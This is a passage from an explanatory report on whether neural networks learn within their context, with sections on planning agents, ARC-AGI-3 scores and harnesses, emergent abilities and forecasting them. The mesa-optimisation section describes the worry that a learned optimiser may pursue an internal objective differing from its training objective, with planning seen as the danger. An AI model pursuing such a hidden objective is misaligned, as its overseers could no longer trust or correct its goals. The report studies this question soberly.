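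For each token, every layer of Llama produces 8,192 activations, which mix many concepts. The researchers separated these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of 80 layers rose and fell with the temporal-difference error, jumping when a reward or a change of state was unexpected. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variation.

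With so many features to choose from, one might correlate with the error by chance, so the researchers set this feature to zero while Llama played. Llama scored worse, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Zeroing the feature least related to the error did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. This control is fairly weak, since a feature unrelated to the task might have little effect on anything. But when the researchers forced the chosen feature to a large negative value, later layers also tracked the expected rewards less closely, as expected if those layers depend on the error.

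In another experiment, Llama read a long list of words generated by a random walk between linked places, without any rewards. It could learn to predict the next place by counting which places follow each other. It could also use temporal-difference learning to estimate how often each place will come up in the near future. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error from the second method, but the best match for the surprise signal from counting reached only 0.18. Zeroing one feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. (Several places can follow each one, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong.)

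The same experiment shows why a probe isn't enough on its own. The walk moved between clusters of places, and a probe could identify which places linked one cluster to another, even though Llama didn't need this information to predict the next word.

The results are good evidence that Llama uses something like a prediction error when it learns from rewards in its context. Demircan and colleagues did not find out how Llama computes the error or uses it to revise its estimates, and they tested only one family of models. Jiuqi Wang's proof covers every step of the learning procedure, but for a far simpler network that never has to choose an action.

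Agents trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning are not well understood either. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that such agents sometimes get worse with more experience. They describe the adaptation as similar to a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when high rewards follow, but they call this a working interpretation, not a formal equivalence. When they trained an agent to predict its future reward and write the prediction into its context, it adapted more reliably. The older agents may have lacked a good estimate of future reward, though the extra training signal may also have helped.

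### Finding a route from stored experience

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, came closer to a complete description, using a transformer with only three layers. Its context contained a record of somebody else's exploration of an unfamiliar maze. Each entry gave a place, a move, the next place and any reward. The network then received a starting place and had to choose the best move towards the reward. Fang and Rajan supplied the correct moves during training, so the outer process was supervised. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new mazes.

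In 5-by-5 grids, the network did almost as well as possible once the record contained one visit to the reward. Even when the record showed only a roundabout route, the network found a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

The researchers first checked whether the network was following estimates of future reward, as a model-free learner would. In the grids, a probe could read such estimates from the activations, but it worked better when the researchers redefined the estimates by straight-line distance to the goal. This suggests that the probe was picking up geometry rather than future reward. In branching mazes, the probe could read the estimates only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the network from further away.

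A model-based planner would have to use its records of the places between the start and the goal. Fang and Rajan blocked the network's access to those records at the moment of choice, and it could still choose correctly.

They propose that in the grids, the network uses the record to work out where each place lies, calculates the direction from the start to the goal, and moves that way. A probe could read both the position and the direction by the second layer, even in new grids. Blocking the second layer's access to records near the start or the goal made the network's choices worse.

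In the branching mazes, the network used a different method. The test maze had 127 places. The best move was to stay at the reward and, from all but six of the other places, to head back towards the entrance. Those six lay on the path from the entrance to the reward. The network marked the entries in its record that belonged to this path. If its current place appeared in a marked entry, it made the move recorded there, and otherwise it headed back. Its choices stayed the same when the researchers restricted the last layer to marked entries for the current place, but got worse when the layer could use only unmarked entries.

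Fang and Rajan conclude that the network is neither a standard model-free learner nor a standard model-based one. They contrast this with earlier work, including the 2016 DeepMind study, that inferred model-based planning from behaviour. But the network seems to mark the path by linking moves backwards from the reward, as a planner might. Because the record comes before the starting place in the input, the network does this before it knows where it will start. The experiments therefore rule out planning at the moment of choice more clearly than planning in advance.

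A network trained by reward might also solve the mazes differently from one trained on correct answers. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks on the same decision task, some with rewards and others with correct answers. The networks trained on correct answers nearly always represented the evidence as a steady pattern of activity, while the reward-trained ones often used oscillations.

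### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without building in a planner. The trained network solved more puzzles when it had extra steps of computation before its first move. Neither the board nor the weights changed during those steps, so the improvement had to come from further processing of the same position.

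That processing could have been planning, but the network might just have needed longer to register the position properly. In 2023, Conjecture called the evidence "pretty weak" because it was only behavioural, and urged researchers to look inside similar agents.

Two later groups did so with networks of the same general design. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that their agent sometimes walked in circles early in a puzzle, and did so less when it received extra computing steps beforehand. It had apparently learned to gain time by circling. They also used probes to read its upcoming moves from its activations. Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would later push a box off that square. The readings formed a route, which the network extended and revised during its computing steps. When the researchers changed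 the activations to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow that one.

The intervention matters because a probe might have detected only a by-product of the decision. If changing the represented route changes later moves, the network is using that route to choose them. Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

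The Sokoban network's planning is not learning to learn, because a player can see the whole board and has no hidden rule to discover. The network can plan without learning anything new about its task. An induction head does pick up new associations from the context, but it does not compare plans.

### Adaptation, search and objectives

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned optimiser, meaning a network that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This is a stricter condition than adaptation. They were concerned that the internal objective might differ from the one used in training.

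Most of the networks in these studies adapt, and in several cases researchers have used interventions to identify parts of the procedure. Fewer of the networks search. A bandit network can reach the best policy by keeping counts, and Fang and Rajan's network can follow a calculated direction without comparing alternative routes. The Sokoban network comes much closer to searching, since it builds and revises a route before acting.

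The gradient-descent networks are a borderline case of mesa-optimisation. Von Oswald and colleagues call them mesa-optimisers to emphasise that training produced the optimisation procedure. Over several layers, such a network improves a small internal model step by step. But in the example with two data points, the layer only multiplies and adds, without computing the squared error or comparing candidate values of $w$. The researchers use the squared error to describe the calculation, and whether it also counts as represented in the network depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Either way, the squared error measures how well the internal model fits the data, which is close to what training rewarded.

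Conjecture counts every agent with an inner reinforcement-learning process as a learned optimiser, but considers planning the real source of danger. It gives a theoretical reason to expect planning in larger agents. According to Ortega's formula, an ideal agent weighs the best action in each possible task by the probability of that task. A network could approximate this by simulating a few likely tasks, predicting the results of its actions in each, and choosing the action that does best overall. Conjecture concedes that the network might instead learn shortcuts that approximate the whole formula at once. Fang and Rajan's results show that such shortcuts can work well, at least in small mazes.

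The evidence that any of these networks has an objective of its own is weaker still. The Sokoban network plans routes that bring boxes to their targets, which is what training rewarded. It might represent that goal internally and use it to evaluate plans, or it might only have learned good rules of thumb for extending routes. Both would produce the same behaviour on ordinary puzzles. Altering a planned route shows that the network acts on its plans, but not how it chooses between them. To learn that, researchers would have to find whatever ranks the plans, change it, and see whether the network then planned competently for a different result.

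In several of the other systems, people supplied the objective. DeepMind's XLand agent received a goal with every task, and Demircan and colleagues instructed Llama to maximise reward. If a system competently pursues a goal given in its input, that is not evidence that its weights encode a separate goal.

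## Tests that show whether a system is learning as it plays

Testers can often tell from a system's behavior alone whether it learns during play. They check whether it improves from one attempt to the next, then remove the things it could be learning from, one at a time.

### The test and its controls

First, the tester freezes the weights, because some systems keep adjusting theirs during a test, which is also learning, but by the outer process. This technique, called test-time training, reached 53.5% in a 2024 contest on ARC-AGI-1, a set of picture puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

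Next, the tester chooses tasks the system has not seen before, gives it several attempts at each, and plots the average score on first attempts, second attempts and so on. Each average has to include every task, or the curve may rise only because the harder tasks have dropped out.

The tester then runs the test twice more. In one run, the tester erases the system's memory before every attempt. If the score still rises, the later attempts were easier, the weights were not really frozen, or some record of earlier attempts survived. In the other run, the system keeps its memory, but after each attempt the tester shows it the result of a different, randomly chosen attempt while scoring it on its actual result. If the score still rises, the system is gaining from something other than its results, such as familiarity with the environment. DeepMind used a variant of these controls in 2016 when it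 removed the reward input, as did OpenAI when it wiped the robot hand's memory.

In this invented example, each game takes place in an unfamiliar building with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green button. One colour is right for the whole game. On each attempt, the agent has half a minute to reach and press a button, and a sound then signals whether the colour was right. Between attempts the buttons swap places at random, but the walls stay where they are. A tester runs an agent through 1,000 games in each condition and records how often it presses the right button.

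| Condition (invented results) | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and feedback intact | 20% | 41% | 68% | 93% |
| Memory erased before each attempt | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Feedback shuffled | 20% | 23% | 25% | 25% |

On its first attempt, the agent reaches a button in time in 80% of games and has a one-in-four chance of picking the right colour, so it succeeds in 20% of games. With its memory erased, every attempt is like the first. With shuffled feedback, it learns its way around and soon reaches a button every time, but it still has to guess the colour, so its success rate can't exceed 25%. Only about 5 of the 73 percentage points gained in the top row would have come without useful feedback.

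The tester has to score each attempt separately, because extra tries make at least one success more likely even for an agent with no memory. This agent would succeed at least once in 59% of games.

The controls can also go wrong. For example, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how DeepMind's AdA receives information about the current trial as an input. A tester who erased AdA's memory before a late trial would have to reset that input too. Otherwise AdA might not explore, because exploring so late rarely helped in training, and its score could fall for that reason. Shuffled feedback misleads the agent as well as depriving it of information, so withholding the feedback altogether is a useful extra check.

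### A fixed skill, a familiar task or a new rule

An agent with a fixed skill does about as well on its first attempt as on its last, and neither control makes much difference. For instance, if the right button always glowed, an agent trained to press glowing buttons would not need its memory or the sound.

Task identification is harder to tell from learning a new rule, because both produce the pattern in the table. Suppose that in all the invented agent's training games, one colour was right for the whole game. The agent may then only be able to work out which of four familiar cases it is in. To check, the tester changes the kind of rule and makes the northernmost button always right, whatever its colour. An agent that considers only colours will now score 20%, 23%, 25% and 25%, just as it did with shuffled feedback. The buttons trade places at random, so a colour that worked once is no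 more likely to work again. An agent that can learn the new rule also starts at 20% but climbs past 25%, though probably more slowly than before, since it has more possibilities to rule out.

This test depends on knowing what the agent trained on. If some of its training games had rules about position, a rule about the northernmost button is a familiar case. Raventós and colleagues could calculate what each kind of learner would answer, but nobody can do that for most games.

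A remembered sequence of moves can also pass for a rule. In AdA's tests, the world returned to the same starting state after every trial, except for the direction the agent faced, so AdA could have improved partly by repeating what had worked. A tester could keep the hidden rule, rearrange the room and see how much of the improvement survives. (In the invented game, the buttons trade places for this reason.)

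### Bengali, and other tasks that were not new

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI program had taught itself Bengali, which it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that the AI could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM, the Google language model she took to be behind the claim, had Bengali in its training data. Google's paper on PaLM put the share at about 0.026%. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so that is about 200 million tokens of Bengali, probably equivalent to hundreds of books.

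A few lines of Bengali can only have helped the model identify the task, as with GPT-3's French. The result may still have been unintended, since a model can learn to translate from text that nobody collected for that purpose. But to show that a model had learned a language from its prompt, a tester would need to use a language missing from the training data, such as an invented one, and see the translations improve as the prompt included more of it.

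Contamination can also be less direct. ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind them, kept the test puzzles private. But when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. These are the puzzles' standard codes, and the prompt included neither the codes nor the benchmark's name. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It also describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. The model would then have practised extensively on puzzles like the private ones without having seen any of them.

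### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly to make this shortcut harder. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A short prompt tells models that they are playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. Models therefore have to try things, work out the rules from what changes, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

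The games contain no words, numbers or everyday symbols, only simple ideas such as objects that collide, fall or pursue something. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who hasn't worked out those rules should get stuck. To rule out luck, the developers tested the games with up to a million random moves and required that no level after the first could be beaten that way.

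Only 25 of the games are public. The private ones are harder and use different rules by design. The foundation does not count scores on the public games, because a program can reach 100% on them by replaying a person's moves. The foundation has published a program that does this.

The foundation says that people can solve every game, but it doesn't claim that a typical person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished all its levels. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

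### Scoring against people

A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score for level $l$ as

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where $a_l$ is the number of actions the system took and $h_l$ is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as they did scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An uncompleted level scores 0. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completed the first $k$, is

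$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count for more, and a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. Suppose a system matches people on the first three of five levels, needs twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for that game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 · 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all games.

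The score counts only actions in the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much it reasons.

A low score is weak evidence that a system can't learn, because the scoring penalizes slow learners heavily. A system would score 6.25% if it worked out every game but always needed four times as many actions as people. The testers also stop a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then it could earn at most 4% for that level, but it also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth more.

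ARC-AGI-3 also lacks the usual controls. The player goes through each game once, the levels get harder, and there is no standard run with the memory erased. The case that the player is learning depends instead on the games being new and on random moves not being enough to win them.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and completed no other levels would have scored 6.7%, so Opus rarely completed even the first levels efficiently. Two later models scored lower, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

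Part of the difficulty was how the games were presented. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games at release, cleared every level of the five imitations without being told the rules. The imitations are not exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But the result makes it unlikely that Gemini was simply unable to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game.

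Another part was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, sends its moves back and controls what stays in its context. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 pictures fit, while a game can produce hundreds.

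OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long, a step called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model on games that anyone can look up, but prior knowledge of the games can't easily explain the difference, because both scores come from the same model and the same games.

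In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on 55 private games, by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
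|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The figures most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

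Some of the publicity compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

### Where Astra's learning happens

Astra has the same weights in both harnesses, but the adapter changes what carries over from one turn to the next, so the comparison is a partial version of the memory control. With maximum effort, Astra scores about 36 points lower in the standard harness, where it has to rely on its own notes. This is strong evidence that much of its success depends on information it gathers during the game. Memory's full contribution must be larger, because the standard harness still lets Astra keep notes.

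Astra's notes contain some of what it learned. It wrote them in a shorthand it made up during play, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Testers could measure how much the notes contribute by deleting them between levels or swapping in notes from a different game. ARC Prize reports neither experiment.

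The no-reasoning row is the most informative in the table. If Astra did no private reasoning in those runs, the adapter had none to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles the history of the game. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which it could carry forward.

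ARC Prize describes the adapter as a way of managing the model's own context and mentions no advice about how to play. That doesn't fit well with TNW's headline, which credits the harness for the result, or with the critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, who blame heavy prompt optimisation. More accurately, the frozen weights supply the method of learning, while software outside the network keeps a growing record of what Astra learns about a particular game. Without that record, the method has much less to work with. The adapter score is the better guide to what a company's product can learn in use, but the standard score is fairer for comparing models. Outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly what Astra carries forward.

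Other harnesses do contribute knowledge or tools. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation takes this as proof that people had built strategies into the harness that suited only some games. It also argues that Opus must have been able to read the grids all along. That is less certain, because the Duke harness let the model process its records with code, so the model may have relied partly on code to read the grids.

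In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for moving patrols, and it used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Part of what it had learned was now stored in files, so starting a new conversation without deleting them would not have erased its memory.

Developers now report near-perfect scores with several such set-ups. Tycho, a system that can have a separate program build and test a working model of each game, scored 100% on the public games, according to its developers' entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. Neither self-reported score can be compared with an official one without knowing that the games and rules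 were the same.

None of this rules out help from training. A model trained on thousands of similar games would also need fewer actions than a person, because it would recognise many of the rules instead of discovering them. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect the training data of a company's model. The private games make it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions, but they protect less well against general practice at this kind of game, which the foundation thinks is how models got past its earlier puzzles.

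Newer models have narrowed the gap between scores with the adapter and scores on the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the foundation released in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, a gap of about 30 points, compared with 37 between its predecessor's best scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%. Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra score almost the same when their full history is available, but differ by about 20 points when they have to choose for themselves what to write down.

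## Whether the ability appears suddenly, and whether it can be forecast

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, partly because the scoring formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions. If a system goes from needing four times as many actions as people on a level to needing twice as many, its score for that level rises by about 19 percentage points. If it halves its actions again, it gains another 75 points.

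An ability can seem sudden because it is missing from small models but present in larger ones, or because it forms within a short stretch of a single training run. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because researchers comparing model sizes usually test each model only at the end of its training. Learning to learn can also set in abruptly as the number of training tasks grows.

### Jumps between small and large models

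Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extending the trend from small models would not have predicted it. Many of their examples come from few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples before it answers. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues add that better training data could lower such a threshold.

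GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, but the 540-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM later scored above chance without the changes they had proposed.

These results are only indirect evidence about in-context learning. They show whether a model can do a task when given examples, but not how much the examples help. A larger model may score higher because it knows more arithmetic. To find a jump in in-context learning, researchers would have to compare scores with and without examples at every model size.

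Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and it scores only if all ten are right. It then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. When $p$ rises from 0.45 to 0.7, success rises from 0.03% to about 3%, which a short test could easily miss. When $p$ rises by the same amount again, to 0.95, success rises to about 60%.

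For an answer of $K$ tokens, the general version is

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^K = \exp\left(-K\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative constant. The expression $(N/c)^\alpha$ is the model's average loss per token, which falls smoothly as models grow. The researchers acknowledge that tokens in a real answer aren't independent, but they found that the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

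"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or remove to correct the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance under the original scoring.

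The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two kinds of score accounted for over 92% of the jumps that an earlier annotator had identified by hand. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the right option was the model's most probable choice. The researchers also deliberately produced an apparent jump in a handwritten-character task adapted from Chan and colleagues. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size, but it seemed to jump when a network had to classify several images correctly to score at all.

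The same effect could distort a test of learning to learn. In a game that takes ten correct steps to win, a small model might improve from 50% to 70% accuracy per step between its first and last attempts, and a large one from 75% to 95%. Both gain 20 percentage points per step, but the small model's win rate rises from 0.1% to 3% and the large one's from 6% to 60%. A tester who counts only wins might conclude that the ability to learn had appeared between the two sizes.

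All-or-nothing scores are still often the right ones, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling an ability unpredictable when another score would have made it predictable, but not to using all-or-nothing scores, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes. They also don't claim that language models have no emergent abilities.

### What a change of score doesn't remove

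Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores hadn't improved. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a chain of correct steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that choosing an option also has a threshold, since the probability a model gives to the right option can climb for a long time before it overtakes the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots this probability for two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It still turned upwards only after the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain value. Snell and colleagues, whose forecasting method is described below, found the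 same on MMLU and on another test, CommonsenseQA. Changing the score therefore removes only some of the jumps.

Chance can also produce a jump. A typical chart of ability against model size shows only one training run per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many sizes, runs that differed only in their random seed fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A chart with one run per size could therefore show either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

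Suppose that one run in ten succeeds at a small size, five in ten at a medium size and nine in ten at a large one. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see failure at the small size and success at the large one, with a jump somewhere between, while training a hundred at each size would show a steady rise in the share of successful runs. The photograph game had the same problem, since most agents never mastered it and a single run would have shown either full success or failure.

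*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia, a family of language models with ten training runs at each size. Some of the smallest models never learned to do a task that involved repetition. All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million learned to do it, but at different points in training. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average.

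The dispute was still unsettled in October 2026, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness as contested. The scoring argument explains many of the original examples, especially those with long answers marked all or nothing, but not the turning points that remain under a smoother score. A developer who trains only one large model also can't average out the random variation between training runs.

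### How a circuit can form quickly

Within a single training run, a new ability often forms without a visible change in the overall loss, because the loss is averaged over every prediction the model makes. Suppose a new circuit (a group of components that together carry out one operation) cuts the loss from 4 to 1 on one prediction in fifty. The average loss falls by only 0.06, which is hard to notice on a curve that is already falling. If many circuits form at different times, their combined effect can look smooth.

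A circuit can form quickly because its parts are useful only in combination. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a simplified network that has to label an item by finding its copy among $n$ labelled examples. One number, $\beta$, sets how strongly the network's attention favours the copy. Another, $w$, sets how much the output depends on whatever the attention finds. The share of attention that goes to the copy is

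$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + n - 1}$$

With 100 examples, this share rises from 1% when $\beta$ is 0 to 17% when $\beta$ is 3, 60% at 5 and 92% at 7.

Both numbers start near zero, and increasing either one helps little while the other is small. With a small $\beta$, the attention returns little more than the average of all the labels, and with a small $w$, the attention has almost no effect on the output. Training therefore changes both very slowly at first. Once they have grown a little, an increase in one makes an increase in the other more useful, and the rest of the change is fast. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar two-number analysis, in which training passes through a plateau, a steep drop and a second plateau. The loss itself falls sharply in that case because the network has little else to learn.

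### Developmental stages

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes without choosing a circuit in advance. They trained two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000 weights, had to learn a new linear relationship from the examples in each input, much like the networks of Raventós and colleagues.

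At many checkpoints, they estimated a quantity called the local learning coefficient. It measures, roughly, how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to perform as it does. Imagine all the small changes to the weights that raise the loss by no more than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks too, approximately as

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

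where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $c$ a constant. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) If the loss grows with the square of a weight's distance from its best value, that weight contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$. If it grows with the fourth power, the weight contributes 1/4, and a weight that makes no difference contributes nothing. With three weights of the first kind, $\lambda$ is 3/2, so dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 divides the volume by 1,000. If one of the three stops mattering, $\lambda$ falls to 1, and the volume shrinks only by a factor of 100. The coefficient can therefore serve as a measure of the network's complexity.

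Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so the researchers used an estimate:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right] - \ell_n(w^*)\right]$$

They started from a checkpoint's weights, $w^*$, and nudged them at random many times, while pulling them towards a low loss and back towards $w^*$. The expression in brackets is the average loss during this process minus the loss at the start. The factor $n\beta$, which was about 22 for the language model, scales this difference. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one for attention. If nudging the weights hardly raises the loss, many nearby settings work almost equally well and the coefficient is low.

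Hoogland and colleagues marked a boundary wherever the curve of these estimates levelled off, then looked for changes in the network between the boundaries. The language model went through these stages:

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word order |
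| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The second network first learned to ignore its examples and predict zero, the best guess without any information. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. Over the next 280,000 steps, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from unusually large ones. The coefficient fell during much of this period, which suggests that the network was becoming simpler.

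Researchers have therefore tried this method on in-context learning itself, and the boundaries do separate meaningful changes. Other training runs produced similar boundaries. But the researchers chose many of their measures to suit each network and looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, so some of the agreement between the boundaries and the changes could come from searching widely. The results also don't show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in ability. The method is attractive for developers because it requires no prior knowledge of the mechanism. It can indicate that something has changed, but developers still have to find out what changed.

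The results also suggest that whether the change looks sudden depends on the time scale. The stage in which the induction heads formed took 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it, but it looks short on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used to find the boundaries between stages. The heads that later formed the circuit began to connect earlier, during the second stage, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

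### An early sign inside the network

If one part of a circuit forms before the rest, its appearance might give early warning of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small transformers that differed only in random seed. An induction head needs another head that attends to the previous token, so the test used that head's appearance as the warning sign. The order in which the networks acquired this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they later acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training run. The strongest earlier method predicted the same moment for every run, so it could not tell which would acquire induction sooner.

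Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The warning sign appeared in ten runs where the network could not acquire induction, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that combined signs from more of the mechanism gave none. Howe recorded every prediction before collecting the data to test it, so the forecasts could not be adjusted to fit the results.

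Of the forecasting methods discussed here, only this one has been tried on a component of in-context learning. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint about small networks, and the method forecasts an operation whose parts were already known. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for how a large model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### Fine-tuning a weaker model

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use models that still perform at chance on a task to try to predict how much better a later model must be to succeed with only a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in less capable models, and more fine-tuning data lowers the required capability further. The researchers measure how this requirement changes as they reduce the data, then extrapolate to a model with no fine-tuning.

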